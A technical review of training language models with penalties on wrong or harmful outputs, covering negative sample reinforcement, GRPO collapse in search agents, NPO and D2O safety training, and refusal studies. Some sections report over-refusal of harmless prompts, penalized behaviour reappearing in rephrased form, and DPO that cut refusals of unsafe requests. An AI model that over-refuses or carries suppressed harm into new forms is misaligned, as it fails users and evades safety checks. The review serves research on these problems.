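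Negative sample reinforcement used no right answers, retain set or reference model. Zhu and colleagues left out the usual KL penalty because they got better results without it. They added only a small bonus for spreading probability over more tokens, which they used with all the methods. Few methods that their developers call negative-only use so little supervision.

They measured accuracy with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If c of n sampled answers are right, the estimate for that problem is

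1 - C(n - c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With one right answer among four, for example, Pass@2 is 1 - 3/6, or 50%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 falls if training eliminates solutions that were rare but correct. The table gives both in percent; AIME 2025 and AMC23 are competition papers.

| Method | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 | AMC23, Pass@1 | AMC23, Pass@256 |
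|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted mixture | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Penalizing wrong answers raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, to within a point of PPO, and left Pass@256 unchanged. Training on right answers lowered Pass@256 to 91.2%, and at four attempts it was already worse than no training. On MATH, the penalties therefore made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The AIME results are less certain because the competition has only 30 problems. The rise in Pass@256 from 46.7% to 53.3% amounts to two of them.

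Zhu and colleagues found a similar result in a second experiment, with Qwen3-4B. This model has a "thinking" mode in which it reasons at length, and they trained it with this mode switched off. Negative-only training raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reached in thinking mode without this training. GRPO reached 93.9%, while rewarding only right answers brought no improvement.

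The weighted mixture in the table keeps the full penalty on wrong answers and gives right answers a tenth of the usual reward. It matched or beat PPO and GRPO at almost every k. It also avoided the noticeable decline in performance that the purely negative version showed after hundreds of updates. All these results come from Qwen models, which are known for strong mathematical reasoning, so the results may not carry over to weaker models.

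### Why the probability went to right answers

Zhu and colleagues explain their result by how penalties change token probabilities. Penalizing a wrong answer makes its tokens less likely and shifts that probability to alternatives that the model already found plausible. The probabilities of tokens that are almost certain, such as common grammatical words, hardly change. Once the model stops giving wrong answers to a problem, the penalties on that problem stop too.

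The squeezing effect comes from the same arithmetic, but a model that solves 63% of problems on the first attempt usually has a good alternative to its mistakes. Fresh sampling also helps, because the penalties then lower the total probability of wrong answers on average.

The penalty was close to gradient ascent. Zhu and colleagues analyze a loss whose push on a token's logit is p(1 - p), where p is the token's probability, as in WGA with α = 1. But they trained with a loss that divides each token's probability by its value when sampled, so the factor p cancels at first and the push is 1 - p. Clipping then removes the push once the token has lost 20% of its probability, until the model samples new answers. This limit probably prevented much of the damage that gradient ascent causes with a fixed list.

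The two halves of the objective also have identical gradients, because the probabilities of right and wrong answers sum to one, so lowering the total for wrong answers raises the total for right ones by the same amount. With unlimited samples and small steps, training on either half would give the same model. The differences in the table must come from practical details, such as the limited number of samples and the use of each batch for several updates.

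Chance probably explains much of the difference. If the model happens to sample one right answer several times, positive training makes that answer more likely, which leads to more samples and more rewards, and other right answers gradually disappear. Negative training makes a sampled wrong answer less likely, so it is penalized less often later. Zhu and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. The randomness of the model's output fell quickly under positive-only training but stayed close to its original level under negative-only training.

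Negative-only training is probably less noisy than positive-only training when most answers are right, according to a rough calculation that treats each answer's logit as separate and is not taken from the papers. If no single answer is very likely, each sampled answer causes an update of about the same size, so the mean squared noise is proportional to the share of samples used. When 63% of answers are right, negative-only training uses 37% of the samples and positive-only training uses 63%, for the same average improvement. When only 10% are right, negative-only training uses 90% and is much noisier than positive-only training.

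In *HPO*, Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from a task where right answers were rare. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to diagnose faults in mobile networks, using a variant of GRPO with an adjustable weight on penalties. The final reward was 0.83 with a weight of 0.6, compared with 0.72 with full penalties and 0.71 with none. Without penalties, the average answer also shrank to 16 tokens, compared with 653 at a weight of 0.6.

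Zhu and colleagues got their best results by weakening the rewards, and Sana and colleagues by weakening the penalties. The calculation predicts this difference, although the tasks and models also differed. Sana and colleagues did not test penalties alone.

### Right answers that gain almost nothing

Penalizing wrong answers can also hinder the learning of right ones. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies this in GRPO, which scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If six of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, each right answer scores 0.58 and each wrong one -1.73.

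For each question, Deng and colleagues reset the model, sampled eight answers, applied a single GRPO update, and measured the change in the log-likelihood of the right answers. Although the training rewarded the right answers, many became only slightly more likely and some became less likely, especially in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They call this lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalties for wrong answers and kept the rewards, many of the gains were several times larger.

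Fresh sampling did not prevent the problem. The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were almost right. In one example, a model had to count the odd primes below 30. It listed the primes correctly but ended its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalized every token of this answer equally, including the correct steps. In another case, GRPO penalized an entire answer that had the right result in the wrong format.

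The analysis by Deng and colleagues predicts that penalizing a token harms a right answer most when the token and the answer's tokens have similar internal representations and similar prediction errors. They used this prediction to rank questions by how little their right answers should gain. The top ten questions included five of the ten that gained least for one model and six for another, compared with about two for a random ranking.

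Their remedy, NTHR, reduces the penalty on tokens that the analysis marks as damaging. In five training runs, it raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests by 0.8 to 2.4 points over GRPO. The 2.4-point gain came entirely from one small test, where accuracy rose from 35.0% to 47.5%. NTHR also needs right answers to the same question for comparison, and a developer with only negative signals doesn't have them.

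Removing the penalties altogether lowered average accuracy from 41.1% to 39.8% in the one model where this was tested, although the likelihood of many right answers rose more without them. Even poorly targeted penalties were therefore useful on balance.

### How search agents collapse

The same problem can ruin the model in longer tasks. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions by querying a search engine and reading the results in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. Under GRPO, all four models collapsed within 300 updates, and their reward dropped to zero.

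The collapse had three phases. At first, the reward rose while the likelihood of right answers stayed flat. From about update 60 to update 120, that likelihood declined slowly while the reward kept rising. Then the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large, and the model failed. A developer who watched only the reward would have seen nothing wrong until the last phase.

Deng and colleagues attribute the acceleration to a feedback loop. As answers become less likely, penalties on the wrong ones push harder, because the push on a token is 1 - p, where p is the token's probability. The penalties also make similar right answers less likely, which makes the next round worse. Between updates 120 and 140, a single update made right answers less likely for more than half of the questions tested.

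Two features of search tasks make this loop stronger:

- **Wrong answers are unlikely.** Search results come from outside the model, and the model gives lower probabilities to the text it writes after reading them. The probabilities fell further with each round of searching.
- **Wrong answers resemble right ones.** An agent can send a good query and still draw the wrong conclusion. By update 140, about 60% of the first queries in wrong answers had retrieved the same documents as a right answer.

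Penalizing the whole answer therefore discourages good queries. The randomness of the output rose steeply before the first query eventually collapsed into random tokens. Here the increase was a warning, whereas Zhu and colleagues had treated sustained randomness as a sign of useful diversity. Developers need to look at the outputs to tell useful diversity from the start of a collapse.

The remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when an update makes a query or reply less likely. The penalty applies only to answers that GRPO did not penalize, and counts only the tokens whose probability fell. A weight of 0.2 prevented the collapse, while a weight of 0.01 only delayed it from about update 200 to 220. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the average score on seven question-answering tests rose from 0.350 to 0.480. The 0.350 comes from the best version of the GRPO model before its collapse, so the comparison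 is reasonably fair.

The success of LLDS is evidence that falling likelihood caused the collapse, though limiting how far the model moves might stabilize training for other reasons. Both studies of displacement used rewards as well as penalties. Negative-only training has no rewards to offset the damage, which might explain the decline Zhu and colleagues saw after hundreds of updates. They did not test this explanation.

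### Which wrong answers teach the most

Penalizing a wrong answer that resembles a right one can do damage, but such answers may also be the most instructive. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a separate model to produce coherent solutions with wrong results. They rewarded it most for answers that had the correct format, reached a wrong result, and scored well with automatic judges of reasoning. They then used these answers as the rejected half of DPO pairs, with the target model's own right answers as the preferred half.

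The table shows average accuracy on seven tests. All three models had already gone through reinforcement learning. (The averages here are recalculated from the individual scores, because the published ones divide the sum of seven scores by eight.)

| Model | No further training | DPO with ordinary wrong answers | DPO with plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1% | 44.4% | 45.6% |
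| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0% | 27.4% | 28.3% |

Penalizing plausible wrong answers worked better than penalizing ordinary ones for every model, but scores were only 0.3 to 0.6 points higher than with no further training. The main benefit was avoiding the drop in scores that penalizing ordinary wrong answers caused. This agrees with earlier evidence that penalizing "easy negatives" wastes effort and causes squeezing.

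The result is compatible with the damage that Deng and colleagues found. In a DPO pair, rewarding the right answer counteracts the penalty on the steps that both answers share, so more of the training acts on the difference between them. Negative signals alone don't counteract that penalty, so a plausible wrong answer should be most useful when a reviewer marks the step where it goes wrong.

The labels must also be accurate. When Di and colleagues required the rejected answers to be wrong, training raised the model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 33.3% to 34.5%. Without that requirement, training instead lowered accuracy to 27.0%.

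### The argument that prohibitions are finite

Cheng's *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* treats the success of negative sample reinforcement as an example of a general principle. Cheng holds that, unlike preferences, prohibitions such as "Do not fabricate citations" are finite in number, independent of one another and stable across contexts. Each prohibition removes some answers and readmits none, so the set of permitted answers keeps shrinking.

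Cheng supports this with the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that one counterexample can refute a general claim, while no number of confirming cases can prove it. Cheng also points to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Human judges sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so training on their preferences rewards agreement. Cheng expects judgments about specific faults to be free of this bias.

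The appeal to Popper doesn't establish much about training. One dangerous answer refutes the claim that a model is always safe, but penalizing that answer doesn't make the model safe. Adding a rule leaves earlier rules in force, but an update against one output can make a previously suppressed output more likely again. A blank reply breaks none of Cheng's prohibitions, so narrowing the set of permitted answers doesn't necessarily make it more useful.

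Harm is also less stable across contexts than Cheng suggests. The sentence "bleach and ammonia produce a toxic gas" is a warning in one answer and part of a recipe in another. Negative labels can encourage sycophancy too, since a user who dislikes being corrected may object to a true statement. Cheng's proposal to ask reviewers for a specific, checkable fault seems sensible here because it would reduce this problem.

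Much of the evidence Cheng cites involves more than prohibitions. KTO, a training method that uses individually rated answers instead of pairs, needs answers labelled "desirable" as well as "undesirable". In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with written principles, the model writes replacements by revising its own answers. NPO and D2O, the method of Duan and colleagues, also supplement the negative signals. The strongest remaining support is negative sample reinforcement, which comes from a field where answers are unusually easy to check.

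Cheng also predicts that more capable models will give shorter, denser answers and agree less often with false claims, because they have learned more about what to leave out. This result would be weak evidence for the theory, since rewarding concise and truthful answers could also produce it.

### What has to be true for negatives to suffice

**Good answers must already be likely.** Before training, a developer can sample many answers to the problem prompts and count the acceptable ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B passed this test on MATH. The chatbot in the bathroom example would fail because it rarely gives useful advice. Penalizing its dangerous answers could leave it mostly refusing. If good answers are this rare, the developer should add some examples of them.

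**Detection must be nearly complete.** The program that checks mathematical answers catches every wrong final result, though it can miss faulty reasoning that reaches the right one. Detectors of harmful text have no answer key and will miss some harm. Even a detector that catches more than 80% of the harm can be inadequate if the harm it misses is concentrated in one answer.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are harmful, with one answer accounting for 7% and 100 others sharing the remaining 33% equally. One hundred safe answers share the other 60% equally. If a detector misses only the 7% answer, penalizing everything it catches would slightly raise total harm at first, according to the earlier formula for imperfect detectors. If the missed 7% were instead spread over many answers, total harm would fall. Reviewers should therefore look for common harmful answers that the detector misses,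 instead of relying on its overall detection rate. They should also check for false alarms, since penalizing good answers can leave a model worse than before.

**The penalties must apply to answers the model currently produces.** Fresh sampling ensures this, but it doesn't protect good answers that share steps with bad ones, and the search agents collapsed even with fresh sampling. A developer should keep a small set of acceptable answers and track their likelihood, even without training on them. A steady fall in that likelihood is a reason to stop training or penalize only the faulty steps, even if the reward still looks good.

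## Whether harmful behaviour falls or changes form

Researchers use classifiers, reward models and human judges to judge whether training a model to avoid harmful text has worked. By these measures, several experiments have greatly reduced harm using negative feedback with some additions. In other experiments, mostly on different tasks, penalized content came back in new words, or training against one output produced a worse one.

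### Penalizing harmful answers

In 2023, Yao and colleagues ran an early direct test on three models, training each for 1,000 batches of one or two examples. The negative examples came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of questions and answers with human safety labels. The version they call plain gradient ascent still included the KL penalty, which they applied to TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. A second version added the training towards random answers. For comparison, they also trained each model on ordinary books, with no negative signals.

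The table shows how often each model gave a harmful reply to 200 harmful prompts outside the training data. It also gives the share of distinct tokens in the replies, which is low when a reply repeats itself.

| Training | OPT-1.3B: harmful | Distinct tokens | OPT-2.7B: harmful | Distinct tokens | Llama 2 7B: harmful | Distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 80% | 52.5% | 81% | 51.5% | 36% |
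| Ordinary books | 34.5% | 58% | 16% | 57% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Gradient ascent and KL penalty | 3% | 10% | 4% | 27% | 1% | 96% |
| The same plus random answers | 7% | 82% | 4% | 22% | 3% | 17% |

Gradient ascent reduced the share of harmful replies from about half to between 1% and 4%, but most of the replies were blank or nonsensical. The 96% for Llama 2 doesn't show that its replies were good, since very short replies and random strings also contain few repeats.

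A model's rate of harmful outputs can fall simply because it has stopped answering questions. Training on books cut OPT-2.7B's rate from 52.5% to 16%, although nobody had marked anything as unwanted. The model had probably become more likely to continue a prompt as a story than to answer it.

Yao and colleagues claim that their approach aligns models better than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which also learns from preferred answers, in 2% of the computing time. On the new prompts, OPT-1.3B gave 6 harmful replies out of 200 after gradient ascent and 15 after RLHF. But the gradient ascent model mostly repeated single characters, while the RLHF model wrote varied text, with 88% distinct tokens. The version with random answers also wrote varied text and gave 14 harmful replies, about as many as the RLHF model.

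Yao and colleagues conclude that the models forgot the concept of harmful behaviour, because the models also gave fewer harmful replies to prompts outside the training data. A simpler explanation is that the models learned to recognize a type of prompt and answer it with nonsense. Yao and colleagues describe this shortcut in their experiment on false answers, where a model only had to tell deliberately misleading questions apart from straightforward ones. In the harm experiment, the harmful test prompts came from the same data set as the training prompts, and the normal ones came from the same data set as the retain set. Testing harmless questions written in the style of the harmful ones would have distinguished between the two explanations. The moderation model that flagged the replies was also trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, so it probably has the same gaps and errors as that data set.

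### Keeping the replies readable

The D2O method of Duan and colleagues aims to reduce harm without this loss of language. It uses one human-marked harmful answer for each of about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, along with 11 answers per prompt that the model generates itself. The loss is

-log σ(β × A - α × N), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(-x)).

N is the logarithm of r, the harmful answer's probability divided by its probability under a reference model. A is the average of the same quantity over the model's own answers, and α and β are positive settings. Training therefore makes the harmful answer less likely relative to the model's own answers. Without A, the loss becomes log(1 + r^α), which is the NPO loss apart from a constant factor, so removing A tests NPO on harmful answers.

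The next table gives results for Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. One reward model scored harmfulness, where lower is better, and another scored helpfulness, where higher is better. GPT-4 compared the replies with those of the original Alpaca and could rate them as tied, so a win rate below 50% doesn't mean that the replies got worse.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins against Alpaca |
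|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | -11.86 | n/a |
| Gradient ascent | 1.21 | -12.01 | 20.1% |
| D2O without the model's own answers (NPO) | -0.91 | -13.49 | 34.3% |
| D2O without sampling instructions | 1.09 | -12.45 | 21.8% |
| DPO on the full set of human pairs | -3.16 | -13.28 | 40.2% |
| DPO on the same data as D2O | -2.97 | -11.88 | 52.4% |
| D2O | -4.27 | -13.17 | 61.8% |

D2O reduced the harmfulness score by 5.63 points. NPO reduced it by only 2.27 points but still did far better than gradient ascent. NPO's advantage over gradient ascent in forgetting facts therefore seems to carry over to suppressing harmful answers, at least in this experiment.

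Duan and colleagues added instructions, including moral ones, to the prompts they used to generate the model's own answers for D2O. When they left these instructions out, harmfulness fell by only 0.27 points (fourth row), much less than with no self-generated answers at all. This is probably because Alpaca's ordinary answers were often harmful, and training made them more likely while making the marked answers less likely. Most of D2O's benefit thus came from instructions about what a good answer looks like, even though no human wrote the answers.

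In Duan and colleagues' examples, the D2O model refused unethical requests, gave reasons and suggested alternatives. The DPO model trained on all the human pairs still gave some risky replies, and its safe ones were short. Two human raters judging replies to 200 prompts also found D2O the least harmful, with helpfulness similar to that of the DPO model. D2O's helpfulness score was, however, 1.31 points lower than the original Alpaca's. In a separate test on Phi-3-mini, better positive examples raised helpfulness from -2.16 to 0.78 but barely changed harmfulness (-15.13 to -15.35).

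The gradient ascent result conflicts with Yao and colleagues' report that the method nearly eliminated harm. The model scored 38.61% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before training and 38.63% after, and its helpfulness hardly changed. This is evidence against Duan and colleagues' explanation for the poor result, catastrophic unlearning, in which a model loses its general abilities. Training was more likely too weak or too short, as it was in Yao and colleagues' own run after 200 batches. A result for "gradient ascent" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of updates and the added losses.

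### Penalties during ordinary training

Developers can also include the penalties in the training that gives a model its ordinary abilities. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, mixed 1,000 harmful answers with 20,000 ordinary question-and-answer pairs while turning base models into assistants. They took the harmful answers from a version of the same model without safety training and used OpenAI's moderation tool to select them. The ordinary pairs served as a large retain set.

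One of the two penalties compared is the unlikelihood loss -log(1 - p), with p defined as the probability of the whole harmful answer. A loss defined this way hardly affects long answers, but harm fell sharply, so the implementation probably averages over tokens.

The other penalty accounts for meaning. Language models represent tokens as vectors, which tend to be similar for tokens with related meanings. At each position in a harmful answer, the penalty averages the vectors of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and pushes this average away from the harmful token's vector. Moving probability from the harmful token to a near-synonym hardly reduces the loss, while moving it to an unrelated word reduces it a lot. This discourages replacing the harmful word with a similar one but does not indicate which word would be safe. All the vectors have length 1, so the squared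 distance between the average and the harmful token's vector cannot exceed 4. The loss therefore has a lower bound, unlike the loss in gradient ascent.

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham tested the models on 518 toxic prompts from four collections, covering hate speech, controversial topics and malicious instructions. After 500 updates with either penalty, the moderation tool flagged none of Llama 7B's replies. A second classifier still rated their average harmfulness at about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 5, although it sometimes scores safe replies above zero. KTO, which learns from individually rated answers, reduced harm less on the same data.

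The same moderation tool selected the negatives and evaluated the result, so any harm it misses would have escaped both the penalty and the final count. The tests on real prompts are still useful evidence that the penalties generalize, because the models had to avoid harmful replies in general, not only the 1,000 listed ones. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham also reject a common explanation that models refuse harmless prompts that look toxic because their training data contained examples of safe replies to toxic prompts. This suggests that penalties can cause such refusals without any examples of refusing.

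In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) penalized individual tokens instead of whole answers. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each piece of training text contributes to a given model output. For each token in a one-billion-token training set, they estimated its contribution to toxic text and subtracted its contribution to harmless text. The subtraction filters out common words such as "the", which contribute to both. They then selected up to 2% of the tokens, including the immediate neighbours of the most influential ones. They trained the model with gradient ascent on the selected tokens and ordinary learning on the rest.

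Coalson and colleagues report up to ten times less toxicity than in models trained normally, and up to three times less than with alternatives such as DPO. Their test is demanding because it scores the most toxic of 25 continuations for each prompt. Deleting influential documents from the training data had worked much less well. In a model with 160 million parameters, deleting half the data reduced toxicity by only a third and raised perplexity by 21%. Part of the difference probably comes from selecting whole documents, since a document with one toxic sentence is mostly harmless text.

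Here too, the same classifier selected the toxic examples that guided training and scored the final models. It rates how toxic a text sounds, so a polite explanation of how to mix bleach and ammonia might get a low toxicity score. The continuations were also at most 20 tokens long. The results are therefore good evidence that the models' language became less abusive, but much weaker evidence that their advice became less dangerous.

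### The same content in other words

A measure that compares replies with a fixed list can miss rephrased answers. Li and colleagues used an experiment on TOFU, the questions about fictitious authors, to show how much it can miss. They used NPO to remove 10% of the data from a model with about a billion parameters.

One question was which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes her books in. The original model answered that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, the model replied, "She mainly writes in English." This reply still gives the same language, even though both metrics suggest successful forgetting. The measured probability of the original answer dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, and its word-overlap score dropped from 1.00 to 0.20.

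This example alone is weak evidence, because a model that had never encountered the author might also guess English. Li and colleagues therefore ran a broader comparison. They generated many answers from the original model, sorted them by probability, and had a language model judge how similar each was in meaning to the answer they wanted to remove. The most likely fifth were the most similar. The NPO model's answers were only slightly less similar than these, and more similar than those between the 20th and 60th percentiles. A model trained from the start without the removed authors gave much less similar answers, so guessing can't explain the result.

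They also tracked the probabilities of these groups during training. Under gradient ascent, the most likely alternatives gained probability at first, then lost it as the model collapsed, whereas under NPO they kept the gain. The squeezing effect predicts this pattern. The trade-off is that NPO preserves the model's ability to write, including its ability to express the unwanted fact in a different sentence.

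TOFU tests invented biographical facts, not harm, and this difference probably affects which outputs become more likely after suppression. The original model assigned almost all the probability to its answer, so most of the likely alternatives repeated the same fact. A chatbot that gives harmful replies half the time also has fairly likely safe replies, which can gain some of the probability removed from the harmful ones. The share that goes to rephrasings could then be much smaller than on TOFU.

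Li and colleagues also report an experiment more directly related to harm, using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. NPO with a retain set lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 64% to 27% in biology and from 45% to 30% in cybersecurity. Guessing would give 25% in both. But the model's accuracy on MMLU also fell, from 58% to 44%, so the loss of knowledge extended well beyond the dangerous subjects. A model that fails to choose the right option might also still be able to explain the same material in its own words.

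### When training to refuse reduces refusals

Training can also move probability to outputs worse than the penalized one. Preference training often makes both answers in a pair less likely, and the fall in the preferred answer's probability is called likelihood displacement. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the displacement benign if the probability goes to equally good answers and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

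In a simple experiment with a single prompt and one-word replies, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and made "Yes" more likely. With other pairs, the replies that became more likely were harmless. For example, training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" also made "Yes" much less likely, but the probability shifted to variants such as lowercase "yes".

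An invented example shows how the opposite answer can become more likely. Suppose a model's reply depends on one internal number that represents agreement. Raising this number by 1 raises the logit of "Yes" by 1, lowers that of "No" by 1 and lowers that of "Never" by 2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" favours milder disagreement, so it raises the number. If the number rises by 1, the probabilities change as follows.

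| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Never | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.29 |

"No" is now about 49 times as likely as "Never", up from 18, so the training objective has improved. But the probability of "Yes" has risen almost sixfold. Razin and colleagues derive a general version of this result for real models, in which each token's logit depends on a vector, a long list of internal numbers. When the preferred and rejected tokens have similar vectors, their common part cancels in the update, leaving only the difference, which can point towards a token with the opposite meaning.

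Razin and colleagues trained on pairs of positive and negative examples. In the invented example, removing the positive half would change little. A penalty on "Never" alone moves the internal number according to the difference between "Never" and the model's probability-weighted average reply. Since "No" has 90% of the probability, that average is almost the same as "No", and the push is 1.05, compared with 1.00 for the pair. This calculation follows from the softmax gradient, not from their paper. For long answers, the two kinds of training can differ much more.

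Their main experiment tested whether displacement affects safety. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, generated two replies to each unsafe prompt, and used DPO to try to make refusals more likely. If both replies were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one. Refusals on the training prompts instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. They fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

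For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so the model was trained to prefer one way of refusing over another, much like choosing between "No" and "Never". The refusal rate dropped when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, and also when they trained only on pairs in which both replies complied.

Their remedy is to remove pairs that the model represents too similarly. At each position in a reply, the network computes a vector from the text so far. Let a be the sum of these vectors for the preferred reply and b the sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

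a · b - a · a,

where the dot stands for the inner product. A higher score means that the replies are more similar and predicts a larger fall in the preferred reply's probability. In tests on groups of 512 pairs, the ranking by score matched the ranking by displacement exactly, whereas counting the differences in wording did not predict displacement.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made the refusal rate drop again. Adding ordinary training on the preferred replies also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. A developer with only negative feedback can't calculate these scores, which require a preferred reply for comparison.

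Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often worked well, and they don't claim that preference training usually has this effect. Their theory covers the change at one moment of training, not over a whole run. Later work on mathematics by Deng, Ren and colleagues found a related problem with freshly sampled answers, but it measured the likelihood of correct solutions, not refusals. It supports the idea that similar answers contribute to the problem, but it doesn't replicate the safety result.

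The risk of negative-only training is clearest when a reviewer marks a refusal as rude or preachy. The reviewer objects to the tone, but the update may also make the model less likely to refuse, and the training includes no preferred refusal to counteract that effect.

### Effects on other topics

In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) penalized refusals, without providing preferred answers, to test whether a developer could relax a model's restrictions on one topic without weakening them elsewhere. They applied NPO to refusals about either cybersecurity or "safety", a broad category of unsafe requests, and then measured refusals on seven topics. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused for four of these topics and for harmless prompts that look unsafe.

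| Topic of the prompts | Mistral: before | Mistral: cybersecurity refusals penalized | Mistral: safety refusals penalized | Qwen: before | Qwen: cybersecurity refusals penalized | Qwen: safety refusals penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 93 | 10 | 13 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 36.6 | 98 | 91 | 18.3 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 | 100 | 94.5 | 62 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 | 100 | 100 | 71 |
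| Harmless but unsafe-looking | 42 | 44.5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 47 | 10.5 |

Penalizing safety refusals affected cybersecurity refusals much more than the reverse. In Mistral, it reduced cybersecurity refusals to 10%, almost as low as penalizing them directly did, and reduced them more than the safety refusals it targeted. MMLU scores hardly changed in either model, so a test of general ability would not have revealed this effect.

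Mushtaq and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' internal representations. In Mistral, cybersecurity prompts most closely resembled safety prompts, while safety prompts resembled those of every other topic. This matches the pattern in the table, but two target topics are too few to establish a general rule.

Adding a retain set of refusals from the other topics partly limited the spread. With this addition, penalizing Mistral's safety refusals left cybersecurity refusals at 69.5%, slightly above the original level, but bias refusals at only 56.5%. In Qwen, the corresponding figures were 55% and 70%, both well below the original levels. A retain set therefore helps most if it covers every topic that could be affected, and even then some damage can remain.

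They call this spread emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after narrow training. But they measured refusals, and part of a drop in refusals can be an improvement. After training on safety refusals, Qwen refused 10.5% of the harmless prompts that look unsafe, down from 51.5%. In one of their preliminary runs, a penalized behaviour also changed form, and Qwen continued to refuse requests by writing code.

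These experiments penalized refusals, so they don't show that penalizing harmful answers makes a model more harmful on other topics. If the effect of penalizing harmful answers spreads, that could be an advantage, because reducing harm on one topic might also reduce it on related ones. It could also make the model refuse more harmless questions. Testing on prompts outside the target topic would show which of these happens.

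A negative example can even introduce content that the model would not otherwise have produced. In a 2023 experiment by Roger, language models later generated text that had appeared in their training only as a negative example. This is possible because an update against a particular text has to distinguish it from other texts, which leaves information about it in the parameters. Developers should therefore avoid using real passwords or working weapons instructions as negative examples, at least if the model hasn't already learned them.

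### How far the evidence goes

The studies differ in what they penalized and how much they measured. The table distinguishes a fall in the targeted behaviour from a fall in total harm, and shows whether each study provides evidence that harm moved elsewhere.

| Study | Did the target fall? | Did total harm fall? | Did harm move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Yes, the listed harmful answers became less likely | Yes, on similar prompts, mostly through nonsense | Not measured |
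| Duan and colleagues | Yes, by an average harmfulness score | Yes, by the same score | Not measured |
| Lu, Sinha and Varakantham | Yes, by a moderation tool | Yes, on four collections of prompts | Not measured separately |
| Coalson and colleagues | Yes, by a toxicity classifier | Only toxic language is clear | Not shown by the toxicity scores |
| Li and colleagues, TOFU | Yes, the original wording became less likely | Does not apply to invented facts | The facts survived in other words |
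| Razin and colleagues | Training widened the gap within pairs | No, unsafe requests met fewer refusals | Yes, from refusals to compliance |
| Mushtaq and colleagues | Yes, refusals on the chosen topic fell | Not the aim | Refusals also fell on other topics |

The four studies that penalized harmful or toxic text report totals, which can fall even if some of the harm takes a new form. The three that traced changes in form or topic penalized other kinds of output. None of the seven penalized harmful answers without using preferred ones and also checked whether other kinds of harm became more likely. Their results show that penalties can reduce measured harm on a given set of prompts, but not whether the harm shifts to other forms.

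## Steering the freed probability towards acceptable outputs

Negative feedback doesn't determine where the freed probability goes, so a developer who wants to control that has to add information from another source. The easiest source to use is the original model, whose probabilities can serve as a target. Other sources are the current model's likely answers, a reward model that scores any output, and a replacement answer that the developer writes.

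### Training towards the rescaled distribution

Gradient ascent has no target distribution, but Targeted Negative Training (TNT), the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains the model towards the rescaled distribution at every token. It has four steps:

1. The original model answers a set of prompts, and annotators or a classifier mark the unwanted tokens in its answers.
2. The developer runs the original model and the model in training over these answers. Each gives a full distribution over the next token at every position.
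3. At a marked position, the target is the original distribution with the marked token's probability set to zero and the rest rescaled. At all other positions, the target is the original distribution itself.
4. Training reduces the divergence between the target and the current distribution at every position.

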